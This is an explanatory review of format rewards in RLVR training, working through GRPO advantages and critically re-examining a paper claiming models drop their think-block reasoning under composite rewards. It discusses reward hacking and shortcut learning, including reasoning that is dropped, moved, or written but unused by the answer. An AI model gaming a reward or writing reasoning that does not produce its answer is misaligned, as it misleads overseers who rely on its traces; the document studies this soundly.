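# Format shortcuts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: when language models skip their reasoning

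## How a verifiable reward reads a model's output

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own outputs. The model produces several outputs for a question, a program scores each one by a fixed rule, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert and colleagues named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, where a simple verification function replaced the neural network that usually judges an output's quality. RLVR suits mathematics and programming because a program can check whether an answer is right. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before the final answer.

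The scoring program often checks whether the final answer matches a known answer and whether the text follows a set layout, typically a passage of reasoning followed by an answer. Neither check evaluates the reasoning itself. A model can therefore get full marks when its reasoning is missing, appears in an unexpected place, or has no bearing on the answer, as long as the output passes the layout check. Which of these happens, if any, depends on the details of the scoring and of the model update that follows.

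### One training step

In a made-up problem, a teacher buys 7 packs of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. The question is how many pens she has left, and the known answer is 69.

The training software first places the question in a template. A well-known template comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025. It describes an assistant that reasons before it answers, and it specifies that the reasoning goes between think tags and the answer between answer tags. Tags are short labels that mark where a passage starts and ends. An output that follows the template has a think block and an answer block.

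The model then generates a group of outputs for the same question. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs. Each output is a random draw from that distribution, so some will reach 69 and some won't, and some will ignore the template. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 outputs per question and used 32 questions in each step.

To assign the correctness reward, a program extracts the final answer from each output and compares it with the known one. In mathematics, the model usually puts its answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can find easily. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the same convention, with think tags around the reasoning, for models that take images as well as text. Rule-based functions compare the answers; *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025)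 gives Math-Verify as an example. For programming questions, DeepSeek-AI ran the model's code against test cases instead.

A correct answer counts as wrong if it isn't where the extractor looks for it. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the expected answer format on MATH, a set of competition problems, even with examples in the prompt. They replaced a check for one expected phrasing with a routine that tries three ways of finding the answer, and reported that scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points. They used the same routine to compute rewards in training, so even the correctness reward depends to some degree on how the answer is formatted.

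The format reward is a separate pattern match. *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard version, which requires an opening think tag, any characters, a closing think tag, and then an answer block containing a boxed answer, with nothing after it. An output that matches gets 1, and any other output gets 0. A format reward that accepts only a think block followed by an answer block is a strict reward. "Any characters" includes no characters at all, so an empty think block also matches.

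The software adds the two rewards together, and the total goes into the update.

### From rewards to advantages

DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's average as its yardstick. Each output gets an advantage:

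advantage = (reward of the output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here is a group of four outputs for the pen question, scored with a strict format reward.

| Output | Correctness reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think block, then 69 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
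| 69 with no think block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Think block, then 59 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 59 with no think block | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71 (the square root of one half), which gives the last column. Some implementations compute the variance by dividing by one less than the group size, which changes 1.41 to 1.22 but leaves the signs and the order the same. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that the figures depend on this choice, and also mentions the small constant that keeps the formula from dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

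The two zeros in the middle belong to a correct answer without a think block and a wrong answer in perfect layout. GRPO adds the rewards before it compares outputs, so it can't distinguish the two. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this holds for any outputs with the same weighted sum of rewards. Information is also lost when the totals differ. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of two outputs, totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same pair of advantages.

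*GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct output can receive a negative advantage. Suppose three outputs score 2, and a fourth gives the correct answer, 69, but scores lower because it has no think block. The fourth output's advantage is about −1.73, so training makes it less likely despite its correct answer, which is the intended effect of the format reward.

Subtracting the mean also removes whatever the whole group has in common. If every output earns the format reward, each total and the mean rise by 1, so only differences in correctness affect the advantages. If a question is too hard for the model and every answer is wrong, only the format reward can differ between outputs, so the update can reinforce only format. When all the totals are equal, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

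Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes large advantages. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these advantages for a single reward of 0 or 1. If a fraction *p* of the outputs succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failure gets −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). With 4 successes in 16 outputs, a success gets 1.73 and a failure gets −0.58. With 12 successes, the values are 0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare, high-scoring kind of output each time it appears, regardless of why it scored well.

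### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token (a word or a piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. The update divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated the output, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and averages over the output's tokens. It also clips the ratio, so moving a probability too far in a single update doesn't improve the objective any further. In the top row of the table, the opening think tag, the line of working and the final 69 all get an advantage of 1.41. A mistake in the think block would also get 1.41 if the final answer were still correct.

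The reward doesn't score the reasoning separately, but training can still favour reasoning indirectly if outputs that include it are right more often. Suppose 8 outputs in a group of 16 show their working and 6 of those are right. The other 8 give only an answer, and 2 of those are right. With the correctness reward alone, each right output gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. The average advantage is 0.5 for the outputs with working and −0.5 for the others, so training makes written working more likely. If both halves had been right equally often, both averages would be zero and the correctness reward would favour neither format.

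In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, which assigns credit more finely. A trained network scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at that token or later. DeepSeek-AI decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that such models are open to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) in large-scale training. Retraining the models would also have required more computation and complicated the pipeline.

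The update also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the penalty as anchoring the policy to that model. A coefficient called beta sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used a beta of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. In *Tulu 3*, a lower beta let the model move further from its starting point, typically with lower average scores across the evaluations.

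### Why designers reward the layout

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, giving the accuracy reward and the format reward equal weight. It said the format reward was meant to mark off the model's thinking explicitly, which makes an output easier to interpret and to analyse later. The company did not claim that the tags improve answers. It constrained only the structure of the output so that it could observe how the reasoning developed without steering the content.

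The reasoning did develop during training. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and outputs grew steadily longer although the reward had no term for length. In this design, the format reward determines where the reasoning goes, and only the correctness reward influences its content.

Equal weights make the layout worth as much as the answer, and the layout is usually far easier to get right. Liu and colleagues report that when one reward is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights. A large enough difference in weight can help, but the model may still favour the easy reward. They recommend instead that the easier reward count only if the output meets a threshold on the harder one. If format counts only when the answer is right, the four outputs above receive totals of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The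 advantage of the correct answer without a think block rises from 0 to about 0.30, and that of the wrong answer in perfect layout falls to about −0.90.

Their own algorithm, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. This generally preserves more distinctions between outputs, but the two middle outputs would still be tied in this group because exactly half the outputs earn each reward. Under either remedy, the format reward still checks only the tags.

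### Dropped, moved and unused reasoning

A model can leave its reasoning out of the think block in more than one way, and it can also write reasoning there that doesn't affect the answer. The pen question gives an example of each case, and all of these outputs end with 69 in a box.

| Outcome | Think block | Answer block |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. 84 − 15 = 69. | 69 |
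| Dropped reasoning | (absent) | 69 |
| Moved reasoning | (absent) | 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. Take away 15 and 69 remain. 69 |
| Unused reasoning | 7 packs of 12 make 74 pens. 74 − 15 = 59. | 69 |

With dropped reasoning, the model answers 69 without writing any working, so whatever computation produced the number took place inside the network. With moved reasoning, the model writes all its working in the answer block, and a human reader loses little except the label. In the unused case, the written steps lead to 59 but the answer is 69, so the answer cannot have followed from them. This example is deliberately obvious. Real cases can be much harder to spot, because the think block may contain flawless working and the model might have given the same answer without it.

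All four outputs earn the correctness reward. With a strict format reward, the intended output and the one with unused reasoning earn an extra point, but not the ones where the reasoning was dropped or moved. A composite reward that accepts an answer block by itself as one of several layouts gives all four the same total.

Much of the experimental evidence consists of tag counts, which don't show how much reasoning an output contains. An answer-only output, which has an answer block but no think block, may contain a bare number or a full page of working. If think blocks disappear during training, the reasoning may have disappeared too or moved into the answer blocks, and researchers have to read those blocks, or at least measure their length, to find out. Even if think blocks remain, reading them may not be enough to tell whether the answer depends on the reasoning. A more direct test is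 to delete or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

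## An experiment that also rewarded answer-only outputs

In October 2025, Sanyal and colleagues reported training some language models with a strict format reward, which required a think block, and others with a composite reward that also accepted an answer block on its own. They reported that every composite run converged on answer-only outputs, and concluded that this kind of training consistently discards explicit reasoning when the reward doesn't require it. However, this result describes only the tags, and most of the evidence suggests that much of the reasoning moved into the answer block.

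### Two rewards and two prompts

The composite pattern accepts either alternating think and answer blocks or an answer block alone. Like the strict pattern, it does not limit the text inside the answer block.

The correctness reward is +3 for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one, or for an output with no readable boxed answer. In the composite runs, the format reward is +3 for an accepted layout and −4 for any other. With equal weights, this gives four possible totals:

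| | Accepted layout | Rejected layout |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +6 | −1 |
| Wrong or unreadable answer | −2 | −9 |

An accepted layout is worth 7 points and a correct answer is worth 8, so a correct answer in a rejected layout scores only one point more than a wrong answer in an accepted one. Among outputs with accepted layouts, only correctness changes the score, so the composite reward gives no bonus for leaving out the think block or the working. If answer-only outputs are wrong more often, they earn less correctness reward on average.

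The two kinds of run also used different prompts. The strict prompt instructs the model to think first between think tags and then respond between answer tags. The composite prompt makes thinking optional, for when the model is not comfortable answering, and adds, "You can choose to think whenever you feel appropriate". It also allows the model to switch back and forth between thinking and answering. Sanyal and colleagues say they designed this wording to be neutral, and they argue that answer-only outputs under a neutral prompt are stronger evidence of a bias in the training algorithm.

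The wording may not be neutral. A model that follows it literally would open a think block only when a question seems hard, so it might skip the block on most easy questions even before training. Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often each format appeared at the start or end of training. An increase in answer-only outputs from 90% to 100% would be a much smaller finding than an increase from 5% to 100%.

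The strict and composite runs are also hard to compare because they differ in both prompt and reward. Training with the composite reward and the strict prompt would separate the two effects. The prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because a later experiment in the same paper used the strict prompt with three mutually exclusive formats, and training still converged on the simplest one.

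### Models, algorithms and scale

The experiments covered six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They included Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B (7 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese company 01.AI's Yi-1.5 9B. The models were given reasoning problems with checkable answers, from datasets including GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems like the pen question, and OpenR1-Math-220K, a large set of harder mathematics problems.

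Sanyal and colleagues used three algorithms to train LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. For GRPO, they drew five outputs per question and chose a variant that corrects for biases from output length and question difficulty. Plain GRPO averages over an output's tokens, so it reinforces each token in a short correct output more than each token in a long one. The correction makes that bias an unlikely cause of a drift towards shorter outputs.

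DAPO, the second algorithm, also used five outputs per question. It differs from GRPO in its clipping, which allows larger increases in a token's probability (a limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2), so the probability of unlikely tokens can rise faster. REINFORCE++ drew only one output per question, so it had no group to compare that output with.

Each group had only five outputs. If one output in ten still has a think block, 59% of groups contain none, and the update can't compare outputs with and without one. The KL coefficient was 0.1 or 0.3, at least 100 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. If anything, this should have kept the models closer to their starting behavior, which makes the missing figures on starting formats more important.

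A typical run took 7.5 GPU hours and the whole project took about 200, enough for roughly 27 typical runs. The accuracy table alone compares 24 pairs of strict and composite results, which would require 48 trained models, or 360 GPU hours at the typical rate. Some runs may have been much shorter, which could reconcile these figures. Still, 200 hours leaves little room for repeats with different random seeds, or for trying every model with every algorithm on every task. It is hard to tell how many runs the claim about "every composite run" covers.

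The authors name model size as a limitation of their work. They point out that the differences in difficulty between formats may become trivial for much larger models, which could change how training proceeds.

### Accuracy under the two rewards

The strict reward gave higher accuracy in 21 of the 24 pairs, and its average advantage over all 24 was 3.6 points. For Qwen-2.5 7B on GSM8K, the strict run reached 92.4% and the composite run 85.5%, a gap of 6.9 points, although the paper's text gives 7.1.

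Sanyal and colleagues call the results mixed in the table's caption but call the loss consistent in the text. The direction, at least, is fairly consistent. If each pair were a fair coin toss, the strict reward would win 21 or more pairs about once in 7,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the pairs aren't independent. They share models and tasks, and they all share the difference in prompts. The GSM8K gap for Qwen also looks too large to be noise from the choice of test questions, since the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points if the researchers used the full test set of 1,319 questions.

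The losses are small, though, for models that had supposedly stopped reasoning. Written reasoning usually improves accuracy on mathematics problems considerably, but the composite version of Qwen lost only 7 points on GSM8K.

### Accuracy without written reasoning

Three other studies compare how well similar models do when they answer directly and when chain-of-thought prompting asks them to write out their steps first. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, asked models for direct answers to 800 GSM8K questions and cut each output off at 32 tokens, which is enough for an answer but not for multi-step working. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, asked for only the answer, and their models generated about one token. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) has comparable figures for a wider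 range of models.

| Model | Measurement | Direct answer (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Kurtulush | 23.1 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 20 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kurtulush | 13.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 9 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *To CoT or not to CoT?* | 20.1 | 86.4 |
| Mistral 7B | *To CoT or not to CoT?* | 12.5 | 56.2 |

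Without written steps, Qwen 2.5 7B gets 20% to 23% of GSM8K questions right. After composite training it got 85.5%, about 5 points below its usual score with written reasoning. Even much larger models score far lower when they answer directly. Kurtulush measured 39.9% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and *To CoT or not to CoT?* reports 39.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the composite model wrote out its working. If training left its accuracy without working at 23.1%, it needed working on at least another 62.4% of the questions to reach 85.5%. This lower bound assumes that the model skipped the working on every question it could answer directly. If it instead skipped working at random, and scored 92.4% when it did write working, then about 90% of its outputs contained working. Neither estimate is precise, because the evaluation prompts differed between studies, but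 that difference is unlikely to explain the gap of about 60 points between 23.1% and 85.5%.

The gap is so large because GSM8K questions need several calculations in a row, each using the result of the one before. A model applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before it has to write something down. Kurtulush sorted the questions by number of calculation steps. For Qwen 2.5 32B, direct answers were right 54.2% of the time on one-step questions, 18.0% on those with four to six steps, and 7.1% on those with seven or more (only 14 questions). With written reasoning, accuracy stayed above 91% in every group.

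The gap between direct answers and written reasoning barely shrank when Kurtulush switched to a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the pattern. On this version, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 19.2% with direct answers and 84.6% with written reasoning.

The working also has to include the calculations. In one test from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a plan for solving each problem and then answered without carrying it out. It scored 19.6%, about the same as with no plan. When it carried out the plan in writing, it scored 78.7%. Qwen's 85.5% would still be very hard to explain if its answer blocks had contained only a restatement of the problem or an outline of a method.

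This argument works for mathematics but not for every task. Kurtulush found that written reasoning added between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that rely heavily on factual knowledge. A model could drop its reasoning on such questions and lose almost no accuracy, so a small loss would not show that the reasoning had moved.

### Could training have improved direct answers?

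The direct-answer figures come from models without any composite training, so they don't rule out that training taught Qwen to do the arithmetic internally and that its answer blocks really did contain only answers. The evidence on this is indirect, but most of it counts against that explanation.

The oldest result comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K. According to Kurtulush, they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, and it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the steps. That model was much weaker than Qwen 2.5 7B and learned from worked examples instead of rewards, so this is only weak evidence.

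*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) tested a closer case, a model that takes six internal steps and writes no text before its answer block. GRPO did not improve it. One proposed explanation is that the learning signal has no intermediate text to act on. Another is that GRPO usually raises accuracy by encouraging longer outputs, whereas this model's number of internal steps was fixed. Both explanations would also apply to a model that writes only a boxed number. GRPO would have only a few tokens to reinforce, none of which would show how to reach the number.

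Mehrafarin and Konstas provide the best opposing evidence. They worked with hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally at each token. For each question, they took the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt and rotated it once towards a direction they had computed from the model's own chain of thought. Across 25 tasks, including GSM8K, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy from 52% to 86%. The outputs averaged 19 tokens, compared with 245 for ordinary written reasoning. A model of this size can therefore be accurate while writing very little.

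That result doesn't show that composite training would find such a shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas had to know the answer to each question to compute its direction. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, the gain disappeared and Qwen scored 50%. Even with the rotation, the model wrote short intermediate steps when it had to compute the answer. The composite version of Qwen may well have learned to reason more briefly, but brief working in the answer block still counts as written reasoning.

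Mehrafarin and Konstas also mention methods that train a model to internalise its chain of thought, so better direct answers are possible in principle. But composite training would have had to add about 62 points to Qwen's direct accuracy, while going from 7 to 32 billion parameters adds 17. It would be surprising if a short run with LoRA adapters had done almost four times as much, especially when the model could earn the same format reward by writing its working in the answer block.

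### What the answer blocks contained

Sanyal and colleagues show outputs from both kinds of training for three problems. The outputs come from a Qwen 7B model trained on OpenR1-Math-220K, and most are abridged. The correct answers in the table come from solving the problems.

| Problem | Correct answer | Strict run | Composite run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds of a ship and a river | 10 and 4 km/h | Think block, then 4 and 10 | Working in the answer block, then 10 and 2 |
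| Angle of a chord in a unit circle | 124.806° | Think block, then 124.806° | Working in the answer block, then 65.427 |
| Fourth boy's share of a $60 boat | $13 | Think block, then a check in the answer block and 13 | 10, with no working |

All three composite outputs are answer-only. In the ship and chord problems, the model moved its reasoning into the answer block, while in the boat problem it left the reasoning out. Three hand-picked samples can't show how common either outcome was, but they show that answer-only outputs include both. They also show that the accuracy loss doesn't come only from missing reasoning, since the model wrote out its working for the ship and chord problems and still got them wrong. Even in the strict run, the model put some of its reasoning in the answer block, where it checked the four boys' payments.

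Output lengths also help show whether the models skipped their reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues plot the average length for two composite runs that differed only in their KL penalty, on an axis marked from 400 to 800 tokens. They describe the run with the weaker penalty as converging on a "minimal-length" shortcut. But a boxed number between two answer tags takes perhaps 15 tokens, so an average of several hundred means the outputs contained a lot of other text. A separate plot for Qwen-2.5 7B has an axis marked from 100 to 500, and even 100 tokens is enough for several lines of arithmetic. An average can hide a mixture of long outputs and bare answers, so the plots don't rule out some dropped reasoning, but they make it unlikely that most of the outputs in the 400-to-800-token plot were bare numbers.

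### Line breaks in the format check

A detail of the format check could also have influenced which layout won. The check uses regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns, in which a dot stands for any character. In Python and many other languages, the dot doesn't match a line break unless the programmer sets a flag. The patterns that Sanyal and colleagues print use dots for the text inside the blocks. The paper doesn't mention the flag and comes without code, so it's unclear whether the check accepted blocks containing line breaks.

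If the flag was off, any output whose think block ran over more than one line failed the check and lost 7 points. Models usually spread their reasoning over many lines, so ordinary reasoning would have failed, as would multi-line working in an answer block. A bare answer would have passed easily. Training would then have favoured outputs without line breaks, and the convergence on answer-only outputs would partly be an unintended effect of the pattern.

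The strict runs are weak evidence that the flag was on. If it had been off, the strict reward would have pushed models to put all their reasoning on one line, and the strict version of Qwen still scored 92.4% on GSM8K. But a model might reason well on one line, so the high score doesn't prove that the flag was on.

Line breaks could lower the score even with the flag on. A think-then-answer pattern from a later experiment in the paper requires the answer tag to follow the closing think tag with no space or line break between them. If the composite pattern has the same requirement, a model that starts its answer block on a new line loses 7 points. An output with only an answer block can't lose points this way, so it would have an advantage unrelated to the effort of reasoning.

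The code or a set of complete outputs would show which of these possibilities is true. The paper is a preprint, and a search in October 2026 found no revision, public review or independent replication.

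## Which output format is learned first, and what a larger reward changes

The composite reward gave every accepted layout the same score, so a model gained nothing by keeping its think block. Sanyal and colleagues ran four further experiments that varied the reward for each format or how much training could change the model. Models learned to box their answers before they learned the tags around them, but when a think block received extra reward, they apparently learned to write that too. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that models learn the simplest part of a reward first, even when a harder part is worth more, but this "principle of least resistance" is broader than their results support.

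### Three nested formats with equal rewards

The first of these experiments rewarded three formats of increasing complexity:

- **Boxed answer:** a box anywhere in the output.
- **Answer block:** a box inside answer tags.
- **Full layout:** a think block followed immediately by an answer block with a box in it, and nothing before or after.

An output in the full layout also meets the other two requirements, so it collects all three rewards. Each reward was the same size.

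Sanyal and colleagues plot six sets of results, covering Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and all three training algorithms, and report that the rewards rose in the same order in all six. The reward for a boxed answer rose first and usually levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The answer-block reward began to rise steeply only as the box reward flattened. The full-layout reward started to climb last, when the answer-block reward had already risen much of the way to its maximum.

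The paper's introduction says that the most complex format "was never learned". The detailed results and the plot's caption both say it was learned last, so the introduction is probably wrong, although the paper doesn't give the final percentages that would settle it. If the models did learn this format, they ended up writing think blocks after all, because this time think blocks were rewarded.

The design guarantees part of the order. Every full-layout output contains a boxed answer, so throughout training, boxed answers must be at least as common as full layouts, whatever the algorithm. If a model went straight to the full layout, all three curves would rise together, so only the delay between them is informative.

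That delay could have causes other than a bias towards simplicity. The prompt, which is the same as in the composite runs, requires the model to box its final response but makes thinking optional. Before training, the models may also have boxed their answers more often than they used the tags.

The rewards weren't equal either. According to the paper's appendix, every experiment also included the correctness reward, which is 8 points higher for a right answer than for a wrong or unboxed one. If a model gets 80% of its boxed answers right, boxing them raises its average correctness reward by 6.4 points, while adding the tags doesn't raise it at all. A box therefore earned much more than either set of tags, so it's not surprising that the models learned it first.

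The full-layout pattern also doesn't allow a line break between the think and answer blocks, so a model that uses both blocks but separates them with a line break would get credit only for the simpler formats.

Other work suggests that a layout with a think block isn't always slow to learn. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used an all-or-nothing format reward that required four tagged parts (thinking, answer, analysis and confidence) and a valid confidence score. The format reward was nearly perfect early in training for every method tested. But "early" is hard to compare across papers because batch sizes differ. That study used a batch of 1,536 for each update, while Sanyal and colleagues used 8, so their first 300 steps covered fewer examples than two updates in the 2026 study.

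Better evidence supports the idea that models learn layout before they get much better at the task. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained one model with a reward for format alone and another with a reward for correctness. The two performed about equally well on two mathematics benchmarks for the first 15 steps of GRPO, but the format-only model barely improved between then and step 100. The paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format.

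*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates gains in formatting from gains in correct answers by scoring the same models both strictly, where the layout counts, and leniently, where it doesn't. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 13 points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring, so most of the improvement on the new problems came from learning the format.

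### Rewards of 1, 2 and 4

To test whether a larger reward would change the order in which the model learned the formats, Sanyal and colleagues next gave 1 point for a boxed answer, 2 for an answer block and 4 for the full layout. They deducted 4 points for each unmet format. The table gives the format totals under those definitions. The previous experiment rewarded the formats equally, but the paper doesn't give the amount, so the middle column assumes 1 point each.

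| Output | Total with equal rewards of 1 | Total with rewards of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No box | −12 | −12 |
| Box only | −7 | −7 |
| Box in an answer block | −2 | −1 |
| Full layout | 3 | 7 |

With the larger rewards, an output with the full layout gets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and one with only a box gets 1 − 4 − 4 = −7. This 14-point gap is a strong incentive to learn the full layout. Adding a box gains 5 points, adding answer tags gains 6, and adding the think block gains 8, because each step earns its reward and also avoids a 4-point penalty. Adding the think block therefore gains only 1.6 times as much as adding the box, even though its reward is four times as large.

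With the correctness reward included, a box is worth 11.4 points in total to a model that gets 80% of its boxed answers right. It is worth more than the think block for any model that gets over 37.5% right. For a reasonably accurate model, the box therefore still earned more reward, even though the experiment was meant to set a small reward for this easy step against a large reward for a difficult one.

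The models again learned the boxed answer first. They made little progress on the other two formats for roughly the first 150 to 200 steps, and then the rewards for both rose almost together. With equal rewards, the models had learned the answer block before the full layout. The new rewards seem to have removed that intermediate stage, since most outputs that gained answer tags appear to have gained a think block at about the same time.

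The paper's abstract says that the collapse persists even when the think-then-answer format gets up to four times the reward weight. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which the model learned the full layout after a delay. The experiment also used the nested formats, so it didn't test whether a fourfold bonus would preserve think blocks under the composite reward. The introduction says the incentive finally worked once it was "overwhelmingly large", but the only unequal format rewards the paper describes are 1, 2 and 4.

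Liu and colleagues tested reward weights more systematically, using a length limit instead of a layout. Their models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the easier length reward first, earning nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell at first.

A further experiment lowered the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how often its AIME answers ran over the limit (shifts of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO). The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only at 0.25, when correctness had four times the weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect, raising the share of overlong AIME answers from 2.1% to 29.2% and accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%. A larger reward can change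 what a model learns, but the size of the change has no simple relationship to the weights.

### When correctness comes before format

In some training runs, the format reward rose later than the correctness reward. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Correctness rose sharply and levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped improving, then rose rapidly.

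Liu and colleagues used the same task and rewards. In the format they describe, reasoning goes in think tags, tool calls in their own tags and the final reply in another pair. Qwen2.5 1.5B produced the correct format 4.74% of the time before training and 76.33% of the time after ordinary GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the model improved on correctness, but its format score was 0%, averaged over five runs.

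The relative size of the rewards probably explains this. Suppose one output in a group of four beats the other three. With the usual division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is 1.73 whether it won by 1 point for format or by 6 for correctness. Without the division, its advantage is 0.75 for format and 4.5 for correctness. Once all the outputs in a group have the same correctness reward, ordinary GRPO scales up the remaining differences in format, while the modified version leaves them small.

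Sanyal and colleagues used this modification for their GRPO runs, but their format differences were 5 to 8 points, about the size of the 8-point difference for correctness, so correctness was far less likely to outweigh format. If they had used a format reward of 0 or 1, they might have found that the models learned the supposedly simple component last.

The principle needs a measure of difficulty that researchers can take before training, such as how often the untrained model already produces each format. If "simple" just means whatever the model learns first, the principle can't be wrong and doesn't predict anything. The tool-calling result could fit the principle if the format was harder than correctness in that task. One reason to think it was harder is that the format check was all or nothing, while the correctness reward gave partial credit for matching a tool's name or parameters.

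The weighting of the rewards also affects the order of learning. He and colleagues adjusted the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever reward still varied most relative to its average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned the format sooner, but learned correctness at almost the same speed. Its overall accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark was 33.53%, compared with 32.55% with fixed weights.

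### Formats that exclude one another

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether learning a box first is simply a step towards the full layout, which also contains a box. They rewrote the three patterns so that no output could match more than one, and gave them equal rewards. They report that every run converged on the easiest format, while the rewards for the other two stayed flat throughout.

The easiest format requires an output to end immediately after a boxed answer. Any text can come before the box, including a think block. The table applies the printed patterns to some possible answers to the pen question. In each answer, nothing follows the box except a closing answer tag, if there is one.

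| Output | Format matched |
|---|---|
| 69 in a box, with no other text | Easiest |
| A page of working, then 69 in a box | Easiest |
| Working in a think block, then 69 in a box without answer tags | Easiest |
| Answer block with working and 69 in a box | Medium |
| Answer block with only 69 in a box | None |
| Think block, then an answer block with a sentence and 69 in a box | Hardest |
| Think block, then an answer block with only 69 in a box | None |

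A model can reason at any length and still match the easiest format. The models' convergence on this format shows only that they no longer end their outputs with an answer tag, or never did. They may still be reasoning, and even using think tags.

The two "None" rows come from a quirk in the patterns. Both harder formats require at least one character between the opening answer tag and the box, so the layout most designers want, a think block followed by an answer block containing only the box, earns no format reward. The hardest format also still forbids a line break between the two blocks.

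These details may explain why the hardest format earned almost nothing even at the start, although this experiment used the strict prompt, which asks for a think block. The models may have ignored the prompt, or they may have followed it and written outputs that a person would accept but that didn't match the pattern. Either way, if hardly any output earned the two harder rewards, training provided little comparison between them and the easy one. Sanyal and colleagues say that the potential reward from the harder formats was never explored, so it is difficult to call the result a preference.

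The scoring is unclear too. According to the main text, an unmatched format gets 0 but the flat curves stay at negative values, which is impossible for an average of zeros and positive rewards. The software probably didn't use the published definition, and the runs may have kept the 4-point penalty from the nested experiment. That penalty wouldn't favour any of the three formats, since each match would still leave two unmatched. The plots also repeat a caption from the experiment with rewards of 1, 2 and 4.

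### A weaker KL penalty

The last experiment used the composite reward again and compared two values of beta, the weight of the KL penalty. With a beta of 0.1, the model moved further from its starting point, earned more reward and wrote shorter outputs than with a beta of 0.3. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the answer-only shortcut is a large departure from the model's original behaviour, and that a model can find it only if the penalty is weak enough to allow that departure.

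The two runs differed only in beta, so the comparison is fair. But a weaker penalty is meant to let a model change more, and it usually lets the model earn more reward of any kind. The same contrast could appear in a model learning to solve problems better or to use a strict layout. Running both beta values with the strict reward would show whether the shortcut needs a weaker penalty than other changes do.

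Two runs also can't show how much the results vary with the random seed, or whether the effect grows steadily as beta falls or appears only below some threshold. The paper likens the run with a beta of 0.1 to training without a KL penalty but doesn't report a run with beta set to zero.

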